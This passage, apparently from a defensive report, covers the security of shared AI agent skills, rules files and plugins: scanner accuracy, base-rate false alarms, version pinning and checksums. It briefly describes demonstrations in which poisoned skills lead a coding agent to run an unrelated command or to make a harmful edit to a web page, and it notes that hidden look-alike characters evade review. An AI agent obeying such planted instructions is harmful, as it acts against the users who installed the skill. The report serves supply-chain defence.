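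SkillGate has the best combination of catching malicious skills and not flagging harmless ones, but that result comes from its own developers. *MaliciousSkillBench* included a harder condition, with skills from sources that the trainable detector hadn't seen. That detector was a simple program that judged skills by their words. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. None of the detectors in that test did well on both measures, but the test didn't include SkillGate.

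Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed. At SkillGate's rates, a scanner would catch about 123 of the 160 and flag about 1,130 harmless skills, so roughly one flag in ten would be right. At the rates in the table's first row, it would catch 146 and flag about 55,000 harmless skills. A registry can't remove more than half of its listings, and it would need many reviewers to check them.

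Many false alarms come from normal behaviour. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a collection of 163 skills for researchers, reports that a scan of the collection produced 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that react when a skill both reads a setting from the user's computer and contacts the internet. A skill that logs in to its own service with a password does both. But the collection's maintainers had earlier confirmed and fixed a real problem that another rule found.

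*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends asking whether a flagged action serves the skill's stated purpose. It also explains why scanners miss malicious skills. Some scanners have no rule for the behaviour in question, and some find the harmful part but don't block the skill. Fixed detection rules are especially poor at catching instructions in ordinary language, because there are too many ways to phrase them. A bad coding rule would be even harder to catch, since these scanners look for malice and whoever wrote it may have meant well.

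### Approving actions and reading the code

An agent's request for approval covers an action no matter how the rule behind it was written. In Rehberger's demonstration with a poisoned skill, a request would at least have given the user a chance to notice a command unrelated to the question. But a request only helps if the action looks out of place. In Pillar's demonstration, the agent edited the web page the user had asked for, and most people would have approved the edit.

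Reading the finished code can catch that kind of change, along with honest mistakes in a template. But reviewers miss things even in careful projects. *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) describes how reviewers and automated checks at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, missed a look-alike letter in a pull request. The project then added its own scan for such characters. GitHub's new warning did not help, presumably because the letter was visible and only looked like a different one.

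No one seems to have measured how often either check catches harmful shared rules. Such a test would be much harder to run than a test of scanners, because the developers taking part must not know what they are looking for.

### Keeping a copy tied to its source

A developer who finds a problem in a copied rule needs to know where the rule came from and whether the source has changed. The simplest solution is to record the source's address and version in the copy. GitHub's gh skill command automatically writes the repository, the version and a checksum into the header of the skill's main file, so the record stays with the skill even if somebody copies it by hand into another project.

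A checksum is a short value calculated from the contents of a file or folder, and it changes whenever the contents change. When the user asks for updates, the command compares the recorded checksum with the one at the source. If a skill has no recorded checksum, the command prompts the user for the skill's source and downloads it again with the record added, according to GitHub's *gh skill update*. This could restore the link to the source for skills that people pasted long ago, though they should save their own changes first.

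According to GitHub, the command compares the checksum recorded in the file with the source, and doesn't calculate a new one from the user's copy. If somebody added three lines to a skill, as in the altered presentation skill that Liu and colleagues found, and left the header alone, the copy would still appear to match its source. To detect the addition, a user would have to download the original and compare the two.

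Pasted rules files have no such command, but an author can put the address, date and version in a comment at the top. Claude Code strips some comments, so the note may not take up context there.

**A named reviewer** can control later changes to a project's rules. On GitHub, a project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to list who must approve changes to particular files. A team could name one person for CLAUDE.md and the .cursor/rules folder. According to GitHub's *Improved pull request files changed February 5 updates* (2026), the redesigned review page now shows these required reviewers correctly. Making someone responsible for the rules would also help with outdated ones, but the reviewer would still need a way to see invisible characters.

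### Corrections that arrive by themselves

Plugins and other installable packages let an author correct a rule for everyone who uses it. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists automatic updates as an advantage of a marketplace. But a harmful change can reach everyone in the same way, whether the author made a mistake or somebody else took over the account.

Suppose 1,000 projects use a template, and a harmful line gets into it on Monday and is removed on Wednesday. With automatic updates, all 1,000 may load the line for two days, and then all of them get the correction. With pasted copies, only people who copied the template during those two days have the line, but they may keep it for years. Projects that stay on a fixed earlier version avoid the harmful line, but they also miss every useful correction until somebody updates them.

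The toolmakers have made different compromises. As of April 2026, Cursor did not let users of its marketplace choose a version. *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that Claude Code updates plugins from Anthropic's own marketplaces by default, but not plugins from third-party marketplaces.

If a new version of a plugin fails the security scan for Anthropic's directory, users keep the last published version and get no later ones until a reviewer has cleared the plugin. When a publisher withdraws a plugin, people who installed it stop receiving updates and may lose their copy, but a publisher can't recall text that people have pasted.

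GitHub leaves more to the user. According to its *gh skill install* page, if the user doesn't choose a version, the command installs the latest release, or the current state of the repository if there is no release. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart can therefore get different instructions. Users can pin a skill to one version, and the update command then skips that skill. Authors can also make their releases unchangeable, so that even someone who gains control of the repository can't alter a version that users have pinned.

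NVIDIA likewise recommends pinning packages to exact versions and monitoring rules files for unexpected changes. Pinning works best if somebody reads what changed before updating, which takes a few minutes for a file like Chang's 65-line CLAUDE.md.
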